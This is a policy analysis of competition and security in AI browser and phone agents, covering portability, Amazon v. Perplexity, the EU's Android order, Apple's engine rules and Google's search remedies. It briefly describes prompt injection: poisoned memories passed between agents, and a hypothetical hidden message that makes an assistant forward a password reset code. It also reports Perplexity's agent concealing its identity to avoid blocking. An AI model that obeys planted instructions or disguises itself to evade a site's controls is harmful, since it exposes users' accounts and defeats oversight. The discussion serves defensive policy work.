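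People can reduce this lock-in by using several agents, as many already do with chatbots. But each agent then has information about only part of their life, and the one in the browser they use every day will probably have the most.

Data portability is the ability to take one's data from one service to another in a usable form. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to apply existing portability rules to agents from the start, but they don't specify what an export should contain. It would have to cover much more than bookmarks:

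| What the old agent has | Can it move? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the user gave it, such as a home address | Yes | Vendors need a common format |
| Browsing history and records of past tasks | Yes | They include other people's messages and details |
| Conclusions about the user, such as a taste for quiet hotels | Partly | The vendor may regard them as its own work, or hold them in a form that only its system can use |
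| Passwords and logged-in sessions | Yes | A thief who gets the file gets the accounts |
| Spending limits and connected accounts | Partly | The new agent may define permissions differently, and each account should approve it afresh |
| Unfinished tasks, such as watching a price | Partly | The new agent must be able to do the same job |

The conclusions an agent draws about a user are probably the most valuable part of the data it holds, and the least protected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to move data they have provided to a company, but the right mostly doesn't cover what the company infers from that data. If an export left out the inferences, a person could take their old receipts to a new agent, but it would have to work out their habits again. With enough records, it might do this quite quickly.

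Browser makers have shown that they can handle the technical work of transferring data when they want to bring it into their own browsers. Edge repeats its import from Chrome at every launch. Atlas could import nearly everything from an old browser, and from January 2026 that included Chrome's cookies, according to OpenAI. Moving data out of Atlas was harder, since in its closure notice OpenAI told people to export their bookmarks by hand. Companies have much more reason to build import tools than export tools, so a useful rule would require exporting to be as complete and easy as importing.

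Moving an agent's memory, unlike moving bookmarks, can also transfer false information planted by a malicious page. If a page got the old agent to remember that a certain shop is always trustworthy, the new agent would inherit that memory. The new vendor would have to treat imported memories as untrusted text and let the user read them before the agent acts on them.

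## When is security a good reason to keep rival agents out?

A company that controls a browser, a phone or a shop may shut out a rival's agent because the agent is dangerous, because it would take business away, or both. Outsiders find it hard to tell which, because the company has most of the evidence about attacks on its own systems and can reasonably refuse to publish details that would help attackers. Its engineers may also sincerely believe in a risk that gives its managers a convenient reason to exclude a competitor.

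Asking whether a restriction fits the risk is therefore more practical than guessing at motives. But someone has to examine the technical reasons for it. Microsoft escaped liability for overriding users' default browser because the government never rebutted Microsoft's technical reasons for doing so.

### The security exception in the Microsoft settlement

The 2002 settlement required Microsoft to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used. Section III.J of the *Final Judgment* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2002) let the company withhold details if revealing them would weaken "a particular installation or group of installations" of certain protective systems, such as those that encrypt data, check who is logging in, block viruses or prevent illegal copying (quoted in Bradner, 2002). Microsoft could keep encryption keys secret, for example.

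Because a draft from November 2001, quoted in The Register (2001), did not mention particular installations, Microsoft could have argued that describing how Windows checks passwords would make password checks in general less safe. The final text required Microsoft to point to actual systems that the disclosure would endanger, for instance by revealing a customer's keys. This follows the old cryptographic principle that a good system stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the keys are secret. The wording still left some room for abuse, since Microsoft could have called all the Windows PCs in the world a "group of installations".

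Section III.J also gave Microsoft some choice about who received information on these security systems. Microsoft could require a company to have no history of piracy, have a real need for the information, let a third party test its program, and meet "reasonable, objective standards" for the authenticity and viability of its business. eWeek's *Microsoft Gets Away With One* objected that Microsoft owed a competitor nothing until the competitor was big enough to be a problem. This is a fair criticism of the viability standard, because a start-up's finances are poor evidence of whether it can keep information confidential. Microsoft's decisions were not final, however, since the settlement provided for three independent monitors on its premises.

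### Four questions

These limits suggest a test for any company that cites security to keep a rival out:

1. Is the risk specific, and has anyone shown it? The company should name the attack and, if possible, demonstrate it on the product it wants to exclude.
2. Does the company's own agent meet the same rule? If Gemini may read the screen and ChatGPT may not, Google should be able to say what Gemini does more safely.
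3. Would a narrower measure be enough? A shop worried about mistaken purchases could require the customer to confirm payment instead of banning agents.
4. Who decides, and can anyone overrule them?

The EU's Digital Markets Act already contains part of this test. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to open their operating systems to rivals, but lets them take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the system's integrity, provided they justify those measures.

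A company deserves some leeway on its own agent. Google can inspect Gemini's code and training, but not ChatGPT's. That is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but not to assume its agent is unsafe.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and it repeated this after the launch. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites by sending a line of text, called a user-agent string, with each request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that revealed the agent, which made the agent harder for Amazon to block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first managed to block the agent.

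In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. Judge Maxine Chesney thought it was a close call, but in March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal. On 4 August it cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

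The two sides disagreed about who enters Amazon's computers when Comet shops there. Comet takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon argued that Perplexity therefore controls the agent and is responsible for its visits. It relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept using its users' Facebook accounts to send messages after Facebook told it to stop. Perplexity replied that its servers never connect to Amazon's, and that only the user's browser does. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address at checkout.

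Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, agreed with Perplexity. He reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and that an agent is a tool rather than a person, so the customer is the one who accesses the store. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed without discussion that the company gained access. Smith added that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could make its own customers criminals for using Comet. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling correct both legally and technically. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalled describing the lower court's decision as "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents.

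Amazon's security argument failed for lack of evidence. Amazon told the court that several researchers had confirmed the risks of Comet. Perplexity answered that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them, and that Perplexity had dealt with them anyway. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Amazon also warned that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option. Smith found this harm too abstract and questioned how much it would damage Amazon's reputation, since customers had chosen to use the agent.

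Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The decision is narrow and does not settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes, whether a shop may ban agents, or whether an agent must identify itself. A company with more control over its agent might still break the hacking law, and Amazon remains free to regulate agents through its terms of service.

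Amazon does poorly on the four questions. Brave and others showed that Comet had real weaknesses, but Amazon didn't show that they endangered its store. Amazon had launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it would need a better reason than the general risk of agents to ban Perplexity's completely. It could also take the narrower measure of asking customers to confirm each order an agent places.

That measure works only if Amazon can recognise the agent, which is the best argument for making agents identify themselves. A shop could then watch for unusual behaviour and trace errors to the right company. But identification also makes it easy to block every rival, and Perplexity had good reason to expect that Amazon would. The user-agent string is also weak protection against criminals, because a malicious agent can send the same string as an ordinary browser. Technical schemes that let an agent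 prove who runs it would prevent this forgery, but shops could still block rivals. A fair rule would require agents to identify themselves and large shops to restrict them only for risks the shops can show, but the Ninth Circuit's decision imposes neither requirement.

### Google and rival assistants on Android

On an Android phone, Gemini can open a food-delivery app, choose the user's usual dish and fill in the delivery details. Rival assistants can't, because Android largely reserves the necessary functions for Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rivals free and equal access to eleven Android features under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act. About 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, so an assistant without these features is at a disadvantage with most of that market.

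Google may require certification for five of the eleven:

| What a rival assistant could do | Features | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Start when the user holds the home button or says a wake word | 2 | No |
| Search data that apps store on the phone, and offer suggestions based on what the user is doing | 2 | Yes |
| Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | 1 | No |
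| Give commands to other apps, operate them by imitating a user, and change system settings | 3 | Yes |
| Run AI models on the phone, and work in the background | 3 | No |

Google must publish its final conditions for certification by 1 May 2027. Google or an independent body will then assess each assistant within four weeks. Google must have most of the access ready by 1 August 2027, but has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

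Google's security objections are more detailed than Amazon's. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, object most strongly to the access to live input. They argue that makers of malware want this kind of continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens, and that Google would have to give it to any app without checking the app first. They also object that users can bypass certification and grant an unapproved app powers such as screen automation, which lets it operate other apps. Scammers often talk people through such steps. Finally, they say that independent certifiers could approve an assistant without oversight by Google or the phone's manufacturer, even though security standards for agents barely exist.

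Google prefers the present arrangement. Assistants already get deeper access to Android through phone makers, which help to vet them, according to Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. A rival therefore has to persuade the manufacturers, many of which also work closely with Google.

The Commission answers that users must consent before an assistant gets any of the features, and that EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Rivals would receive live input under the same consent and awareness conditions as Google's services. If Android shows users when Gemini is listening, it should do the same for ChatGPT, so calling the access "hidden" is an exaggeration. The Commission also wants to act before Gemini's position becomes hard to challenge. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, similarly argues for setting rules in advance, because an ordinary antitrust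 case can take a decade to produce a remedy.

Outside critics disagree about whether the order leaves Google too little control or too much. Daring Fireball's *Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026) warns that it could fill phones with background software that their owners don't understand, as on many PCs. But its claim that Google is allowed no checks on rival assistants or oversight of them is wrong, given the certification scheme. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) warns that Google may keep too much control, because the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival most needs, and conditions such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" are hard for the Commission to check. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper exclude others merely because it didn't trust them, but it now lets Google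 examine whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities, which is close to a test of trust.

Google has shown that the general risk is real, but not that rival assistants are more dangerous than Gemini. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite $442 billion in yearly losses to scams, but that figure covers scams of every kind and doesn't measure how much assistants would add. Gemini is also vulnerable to prompt injection, and Google hasn't published success rates for attacks on its agent in Chrome. An independent laboratory could test whether Gemini meets the standard Google sets for rivals by running the same attacks on every assistant and publishing the results.

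There is clearly a narrower measure than keeping Android closed, because the Commission adopted one. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a think-tank briefing critical of the draft order, had proposed something similar in April. Under that proposal, all assistants would have the same access as ordinary apps, but would need certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deeper access. Google is right that the Commission drew the line in an odd place. An assistant needs certification to search a user's stored notes but not to receive a continuous feed from the microphone. Consent is weak protection if someone has tricked the user into installing the app. Requiring certification for live input as well would meet Google's best objection and leave the rest of the order intact.

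The complaint about independent certifiers is weaker. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. Google also appoints the body that hears appeals against its decisions. A rival that Google wrongly suspends could lose months of business before anyone outside Google reviews the evidence, so the appeals body should be independent.

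Others who oppose the order have interests too. Twelve outside experts signed Google's post. Several are from testing and certification companies that could gain work from stricter rules, although they also know the subject well. Apple (2026), which could face a similar order for the iPhone, told the Commission in May that the draft measures would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks".

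Google has appealed to the EU's General Court against this order and a separate one on sharing search data, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. If the Android order survives, people could choose an assistant such as ChatGPT and activate it by voice, as Sood (2026) explains in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend such an order, so Google has to keep preparing to comply unless the court decides otherwise.

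### Apple and browser engines

Apple has long required every browser on the iPhone to use WebKit, Safari's engine. The engine is the part of a browser that runs a page's code, draws the page and isolates websites from each other. Chrome on an iPhone is normally Google's interface on top of Apple's engine. The requirement also affects agents, because some of the strongest defences, such as recording which script wrote each part of a page, belong in the engine, where a browser maker that has to use WebKit can't add them.

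Apple's security case is serious. A browser engine runs code from every website a person visits, so attackers often target it. To run that code quickly, the engine also needs to turn downloaded text into machine instructions, which Apple doesn't let ordinary apps do. With a single engine, one update from Apple repairs every browser on the phone. Rivals reply that one flaw in WebKit also exposes every browser on the phone, an argument familiar from the monoculture debate about Windows. Someone who hears of an unpatched flaw in Safari gains little by switching to Firefox if both use the same engine.

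The Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to impose its own browser engine. Apple has allowed other engines in the EU since March 2024, and in Japan since December 2025 under that country's Mobile Software Competition Act. In the EU, developers had to meet security conditions, such as fixing vulnerabilities promptly and protecting the browser against memory errors. At first they also had to release the new browser as a separate, EU-only app. In July 2026 Daring Fireball noted that no such browser had appeared, and said the EU is too small a market to justify building one. It expects the Android order to fail in the same way, with Google spending years on features that no major assistant uses. That could happen, but ChatGPT and Claude already have Android apps, and adding new abilities to them should cost much less than adapting a browser engine to a new system.

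In November 2026, Mozilla, Shopify and others asked the Commission in an open letter to enforce the Act against Apple's rules (Levytam, 2026, *Coalition Urges EU Action on Apple's iOS Browser Rules*). The Commission replied that browser competition was one of its priorities under the Act. It was in talks to ensure that rival browsers "can effectively compete" with Safari on iPhones and iPads (Tsai, 2026, *Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority*). It has not announced a decision.

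The risk Apple describes is specific, and attacks on browser engines are well documented, but Google's and Mozilla's engines have run on other phones and computers for years, so Apple could compare their record with WebKit's. Requiring fast repairs is reasonable if Apple holds WebKit to the same deadlines. Allowing other engines only in the EU and Japan is much harder to defend on security grounds, because an engine that is safe enough in Paris or Tokyo is also safe enough in New York. If Apple said that it accepts the extra risk only where the law forces it to, it would be admitting that its own security conditions don't make other engines safe enough, which raises the question of why it chose those conditions. Apple also decides which engines qualify, and the Commission's threat to intervene is the main check on that power in Europe.

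### When forced access makes people less safe

An order to open a system can also do harm, because it may give deep permissions to an agent with poor defences. Suppose someone installs a small company's assistant on a phone to order groceries, and lets it read messages and operate other apps. A stranger sends a message containing a hidden instruction. The assistant reads it while looking for the shopping list, opens the email app and forwards a password reset code to the stranger.

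Phones normally limit such damage by keeping each app's data in a sandbox, a closed area that other apps can't enter. An assistant that operates other apps crosses those boundaries by design, so an attacker who controls it can reach everything the assistant is allowed to open. Vendors' defences also seem to differ a great deal, though the published tests are hard to compare. A rule that admitted every assistant would probably admit some with very weak defences, and users can't tell which.

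Certification helps, but a way around it can undo much of the benefit. In an invented example, 98% of a million users have certified assistants, and one in 1,000 of them loses money, which makes 980 victims. The other 2% bypass certification, and one in 20 of them loses money, which adds 1,000 victims, about half of the total. Google could slow the bypass, for example by requiring a day's wait, because phone scammers depend on hurrying their victims. The Commission has told Google not to add unnecessary friction, so the two will have to agree on whether such a delay is necessary.

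Keeping rivals out doesn't remove these risks either. Gemini keeps the same permissions, Google faces less competitive pressure to secure them well, and a flaw in Gemini could affect far more phones than a flaw in a small company's assistant. Exclusion can also lead rivals to hide their agents, as Perplexity did on Amazon, and a website can't take special precautions with an agent it doesn't recognise.

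A certificate also goes out of date quickly, because a new model can make the same assistant much safer or much less safe. Claude, for example, became far more resistant to attack between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Certifiers should repeat the attack tests whenever a vendor changes the model or asks for new permissions. A four-week wait for each update would be a heavy burden on rivals if Google's own assistant could skip it, so Gemini should have to pass the same tests on the same schedule.

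## What have courts and regulators done about bundled agents?

By December 2026, no court or regulator had stopped Google from building Gemini into Chrome. An American judge had limited the deals that put Gemini on other companies' phones and browsers. The UK's competition authority had proposed a choice screen that could list AI assistants, and its French counterpart had published advice. Some of these measures include security conditions for Google's rivals but not for Gemini.

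### The ruling on Google's search deals

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and eleven states sued Google under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the law the government had used against Microsoft. Colorado and other states brought a second case. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts shown with search results.

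Google broke the law through its contracts with browser makers, phone makers and carriers. It paid Apple, Mozilla and other browser makers to make its search engine the default. Phone makers that wanted Google's apps for Android also had to install its search app, and Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and carriers that kept rival search engines off their devices. About half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Google paid its partners more than $26 billion in 2021.

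Another 20% of searches came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves. Google is the default there too, and Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, accepted that this leaves rivals with fewer ways to reach users. But the government never claimed that Google broke the law by choosing its own search engine for its own browser, and that omission shaped the court's later decisions about Gemini.

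### What Mehta ordered

Mehta decided on the remedies on 2 September 2025 and issued the final judgment on 5 December. The government wanted the judgment to last up to ten years. Google proposed three years and only a ban on exclusive deals, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September. Mehta set the term at six years, starting in early February 2026.

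| Proposed remedy | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app | Ordered | Exclusive deals were the illegal conduct, and Google could repeat it with AI |
| One-year limit on deals for defaults and placement | Ordered | Rivals need a regular chance to bid |
| Sharing of search data | Ordered in part | The illegal deals had given Google data that rivals couldn't get |
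| Sale of Chrome | Refused | Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions |
| Ban on paying for defaults | Refused for now | Browser makers, phone makers and their customers could suffer |
| Choice screens in Google's products | Refused | Courts should avoid dictating product design, and the evidence that screens help rival search engines was poor |
| Ban on Google favouring its own products | Refused | It had no legal or factual basis in this case |

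Google accepted that the ban on exclusive deals should cover Gemini, but it wanted looser limits for AI products. Under its draft, Google could have refused to license Google Maps to a phone maker that did not also distribute Gemini. Its lawyers argued that Gemini had no market power and that Microsoft distributed Copilot this way. Mehta rejected these terms in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 5 December, because Google had offered no evidence about Microsoft beyond its lawyer's word and because the remedy was meant to let others compete, whatever Microsoft was doing. The final judgment therefore puts Gemini under the same limits as Search.

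Google also wanted to keep signing multi-year contracts that its partners could leave annually. Mehta had found that partners tended to renew without seriously considering rivals, so he required the contracts to end on a fixed date. OpenAI or Microsoft can then know when to make an offer. Google must also keep its payments separate for each device and each place on it. For example, it can pay Samsung to make Gemini the default assistant on one phone, but it can't make that payment depend on Gemini's placement in Samsung's browser or on another phone.

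The data-sharing order may help agents a little. Google must give qualifying competitors a list of the web pages in its index, without the pages themselves, and at least two releases of data on what people searched for and how they responded to the results. Competitors can use both in AI products as well as search engines. The data could help ChatGPT find the right hotel's website, but it doesn't include records of what happens when an agent tries to book a room there. The government also asked for the user data that trains Google's generative AI models, but the final judgment doesn't require Google to share it.

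### AI as a reason for restraint

AI hardly featured in the first trial, and no witness there called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Mehta therefore concluded that Google must not use its dominance in search to win the market for AI products, and his judgment covers Gemini. But AI companies were also raising hundreds of billions of dollars, and he thought them better placed to compete with Google than any search company in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. That made him more willing to let Google keep paying for default placement.

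The evidence for this optimism was mixed. OpenAI estimated that it had about 85% of the American market for AI chatbots in December 2024, and that Gemini had 7%. An Apple executive testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI summaries had raised the number of Google searches by 1.5% to 2%, and people were not yet using chatbots for the shopping searches that earn Google much of its money. No rival had taken search market share from Google.

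Later events partly support Mehta. ChatGPT was still by far the most popular main assistant in Zou's June 2026 survey, so a company without a browser can compete, though most respondents had also used Gemini. The closure of Atlas within a year counts against him, because Atlas was the kind of well-funded challenge he hoped for.

Mehta is prepared to reconsider a ban on payments, or a milder version of it, if competition doesn't recover.

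### Does the judgment cover Gemini in Chrome?

The judgment does not stop Google from putting Gemini in its own browser. Each prohibition concerns the terms on which Google deals with phone makers, mobile carriers, Apple or browser developers, defined as those who make browsers other than Google's. The government had asked for a ban on Google favouring its own products, known as self-preferencing, which might have covered Gemini in Chrome. Mehta refused partly because the government had never built a case on Chrome's default search engine. The argument for extending such a ban to an AI agent would have been weaker still, since Google had only added Gemini to Chrome that month.

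Phones may be an exception. The judgment bars Google from making the licence for any of its apps, including Chrome, depend on a phone maker also distributing a Google AI product. If Samsung wanted to ship Chrome without Gemini, it could argue that Google has to supply such a version. Google might reply that Gemini is part of Chrome, not a separate product, much as Microsoft once said of Internet Explorer and Windows. The judgment's definition of an AI product weakens that reply, because it includes any "feature, tool, functionality" that meets the test. Another clause lets Google deliver its search app, Assistant and AI products in a single package if the phone maker can disable the ones it declines, but that clause does not list Chrome. Nobody seems to have tested any of this in court. A win for Samsung would not help people who download Chrome on a laptop, and the judgment excludes Chromebooks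 altogether.

The definition may also have a gap. An AI product counts only if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics, a condition Mehta added to exclude features like those in Gmail and Google Photos. Gemini meets it, but a separate agent that only filled in forms and made payments might not. Google could then, in theory, sell that agent to phone makers on terms it can't use for Gemini. This would be awkward now because auto browse is part of Gemini, but the judgment runs until 2032 and the product could be quite different by then.

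Selling Chrome would have ended the bundle more decisively. Mehta objected on legal grounds that the government had not shown a strong enough link between Google's illegal deals and its dominance, some of which it had earned with a better search engine. This follows the D.C. Circuit's warning about break-ups in the Microsoft case. He also doubted that a sale would leave Chrome undamaged, because it relies on Google for cybersecurity, automatic updates and Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites. A buyer would have to rebuild these services or rent them from Google.

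That worry is reasonable if the sale is hurried, but it is a weaker argument about who should own Chrome in the long run, because Microsoft and Mozilla maintain browsers without belonging to Google. But the worry has probably grown since September 2025, because the model, the critic and the site restrictions that protect auto browse are also Google's.

### The appeals

Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit. Google wants the court to overturn the finding that it broke the law, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It had told Mehta that it already handled 80% of searches before the period in question, and that the government had not named any partner that wanted a different default search engine. Mehta accepted that Google's quality mattered, but found that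 the contracts had still contributed significantly to its hold on the market.

The government wants the appeals court to keep the finding against Google but toughen the remedy. In July 2026 it asked the judges to reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In October the states wrote that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

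The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the D.C. Circuit to prioritize the search appeal and hear it as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Meanwhile, they are still arguing before Judge Mehta about what the existing judgment requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reported Google's claim that the enforcers' latest proposals go further than he intended.

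If Google wins outright, the whole judgment will disappear, including the limits on its Gemini deals. If the government wins its ban, the effect on agents is harder to predict. Google could no longer buy the default position in Safari, which might give OpenAI a chance there. But Mehta expected Apple and others to keep Google as the default search engine, at least at first, because it is the best one. Google would then save tens of billions of dollars a year, which it could spend on its own products. Chrome would also become more valuable to Google as one of the few places where it never has to pay for the default. Neither side's appeal is about Gemini in Chrome.

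### Gemini inside Siri

Apple has chosen Gemini for a revamped version of Siri, its voice assistant. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, noted the deal in comments to the UK's competition authority.

The American judgment is poorly suited to this deal. Mehta had in mind a repeat of the search contracts, in which Google pays Apple to place a Google product in front of users. With Siri, Google supplies a model, and Apple builds it into a product under Apple's own name. The one-year limit applies to Google's AI products, which the judgment defines as those "offered by Google", and it isn't clear that using Google's model makes Siri one of them. Google could therefore gain a large role on the iPhone without holding a default position that anyone could challenge.

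The deal arguably also supports Mehta's view. Apple already had a partnership with OpenAI, so it had a choice of suppliers and could presumably change again. Google won the deal by having a model that Apple wanted, which is legal.

The main security consequence is that the assistants on both main phone systems would depend on related models. An attack that works on Gemini on Android might be worth trying on Siri, much as one Windows flaw once worked on most of the world's computers. But the damage depends on what each assistant is allowed to do, which Apple decides for Siri, so a shared model is less dangerous if the software around it differs.

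### The French opinion

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into chatbots at the start of 2026. The subject had become AI agents by 17 July, when it published its opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The opinion is only advisory, but it is the fullest account so far by a competition authority of how a few companies could come to control agents.

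OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026). The opinion covers agents for writing text and code as well as for shopping and browsing. Two of the three companies reached their position without owning a widely used browser or operating system, so the figure is evidence of concentration but not of the power of bundling.

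A small company can enter the market fairly easily by building an agent on someone else's model, but growing is much harder. It has to pay to reach users whom Google or Microsoft already reaches through existing products. It also has to pay for computing each time someone gives the agent a task, and an agent that works in many steps costs more to run than a chatbot.

The press release, Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, sets out several risks:

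- An owner of popular services could tie its agent to them, or block rival agents from using them.
- An agent could favour its owner's shop, or the shops that advertise with it, and customers might see only a few offers.
- Agents could come between shops and their customers. They bring online shops less than 5% of their visits today, but could bring 20% to 25% by 2030.
- A company that controls the technical standards for agents could write rules that suit itself.
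- The more history an agent collects, the harder it becomes to leave.

Most of these are forecasts. Agents that complete a purchase were not yet available in France, so the authority could not study a French market for them. It relied on about 40 responses to its consultation and a small experiment on how two agents cite their sources. The risk of lock-in is the best supported, since some people already give an agent's memory as a reason for staying with it.

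The six recommendations are cautious. Regulators should use existing laws and try guidance before new rules, and any new rules should come from the EU. Competition authorities should watch whether people can in practice choose an agent other than the one built into their phone or browser, and should look closely at the stakes big companies buy in AI start-ups. The European Commission should consider bringing the online marketplaces that distribute AI models under the Digital Markets Act. Companies should let rival agents work with their services and let users take their data to a new agent. The public should learn more about how agents work, and open processes should govern the standards for shopping agents.

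Caution makes sense when the product has barely arrived. It sits uneasily, though, with the authority's own warning that the risks could materialise quickly.

### The UK's choice screen

Britain has gone furthest towards giving AI assistants a place on Google's own products. In June 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suggested that a choice screen might include AI assistants (CMA, 2025). That October it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label that lets the CMA set rules for the company (*Google's general search and search advertising services*). In January 2026 it began a formal consultation on choice screens (*User Choice Conduct Requirement*, 2026).

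According to EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026), the current plan would require anyone who sets up a new Android phone or installs Chrome to pick a search service. Existing Chrome users would get the choice screen with the first major update after the rule takes full effect, and everyone would see a skippable version once a year. An AI assistant could appear on the screen if it met criteria for general search, technical performance and security, but none has qualified yet. Google would judge applications every six months and report its decisions to the CMA.

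If more than twelve services qualified, the five most popular would get a place and a random draw would fill the other seven. During the first six months, the CMA would measure popularity by downloads from Google's app store.

The companies' replies, which the CMA published on 26 October, mostly follow their interests:

| Company | Position | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Assistants fall outside the search business that the CMA designated. They could push smaller search engines off the screen and reduce visits to publishers' sites | Keeps ChatGPT off the screen in Chrome |
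| OpenAI | Assistants should qualify, but Google should not have discretion over its competitors' applications. The rules should be clearer and the CMA should check decisions promptly | Gains a place in Chrome |
| DuckDuckGo | Counting downloads favours AI apps that people use for many things besides search | Keeps its own place near the top |

Google's legal point is arguable. Mehta found that chatbots retrieve information much as search engines do, but that each has uses the other lacks. Google has itself made the two harder to distinguish by putting AI answers at the centre of its search engine.

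The worry about small search engines is more convincing, because DuckDuckGo has a similar one and would gain nothing by helping Google. If 20 services qualified and a few AI apps pushed DuckDuckGo out of the top five, its chance of a visible place in any one draw would fall from 100% to 47% (7 places for 15 services). DuckDuckGo says people in France chose it three times as often once it reached the top five there. The CMA could avoid this displacement by counting searches instead of downloads, or by reserving some places for search engines.

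OpenAI is right about who should decide, because Google would otherwise rule on whether its most serious competitor may appear in its browser. Six months is a long time to wait to try again after a refusal. The CMA would see Google's decisions, but only in a report after the fact, which is a weak check.

Even if the plan goes ahead, it would probably change less than Google fears. Earlier choice screens barely reduced the leading search engine's share, though ChatGPT is far better known than the rivals on those screens. The screen also sets the default for search. If someone picked ChatGPT, their address bar queries would go to it, but Gemini would apparently still be in Chrome's side panel, able to act on the page. The CMA expects to decide by the end of 2026.

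### AI assistants under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's law has a category for "virtual assistants" that is broad enough to include Gemini and ChatGPT. But its duties apply only to services the Commission has named, and the Commission does not appear to have named any AI assistant. One of those duties is to offer a choice screen for the assistant itself, which is closer to what a user of Gemini in Chrome would need than Britain's choice screen for search.

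The law's usual test for listing a service is at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Businesses that use a marketplace are easy to count because they sign up to sell there, but a hotel whose website an agent visits may never have signed up for anything. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examined whether an agent might instead count as an online intermediary, the category that includes marketplaces. It also distinguished two harms that call for different rules: platforms shutting out agents, as Google might do to ChatGPT on Android, and agents shutting out other businesses, as ChatGPT might one day do to a travel site.

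Google's other products, including Android and Chrome, are on the list, so the Commission could order Google to open Android to rival assistants without first deciding how to classify Gemini. The duty behind that order covers operating systems and virtual assistants but not browsers, so it doesn't help a rival whose agent runs as a Chrome extension on a laptop.

A different duty might apply to the Gemini button in Chrome. Google has to let people easily change Chrome settings that steer them to its own services. A rival could argue that the button is such a setting and that users should be able to set it to open Claude or ChatGPT instead. Google would answer that the Gemini panel does not steer anyone until they open it. The rival's argument would be stronger if Chrome began to send requests from the address bar to Gemini. The Commission has apparently not taken a position on this argument.

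Ordinary competition law can sometimes work faster. The Commission has imposed interim measures, which are temporary orders issued before a case ends, requiring Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants. Meta offers its own agent, Muse, in WhatsApp. Of the measures so far, this one comes closest to addressing the problem of an agent bundled with a product people already use, and the Commission acted before the market had settled.

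### Security conditions for everyone but the owner

| Measure | Security condition | Who has to meet it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| American judgment | Data security standards, regular audits and a new certificate every year | Companies that receive Google's search data | The Justice Department and the states, with a committee of experts |
| UK choice screen (proposed) | Technical and security criteria | Assistants that want a place on the screen | Google, which reports to the CMA |
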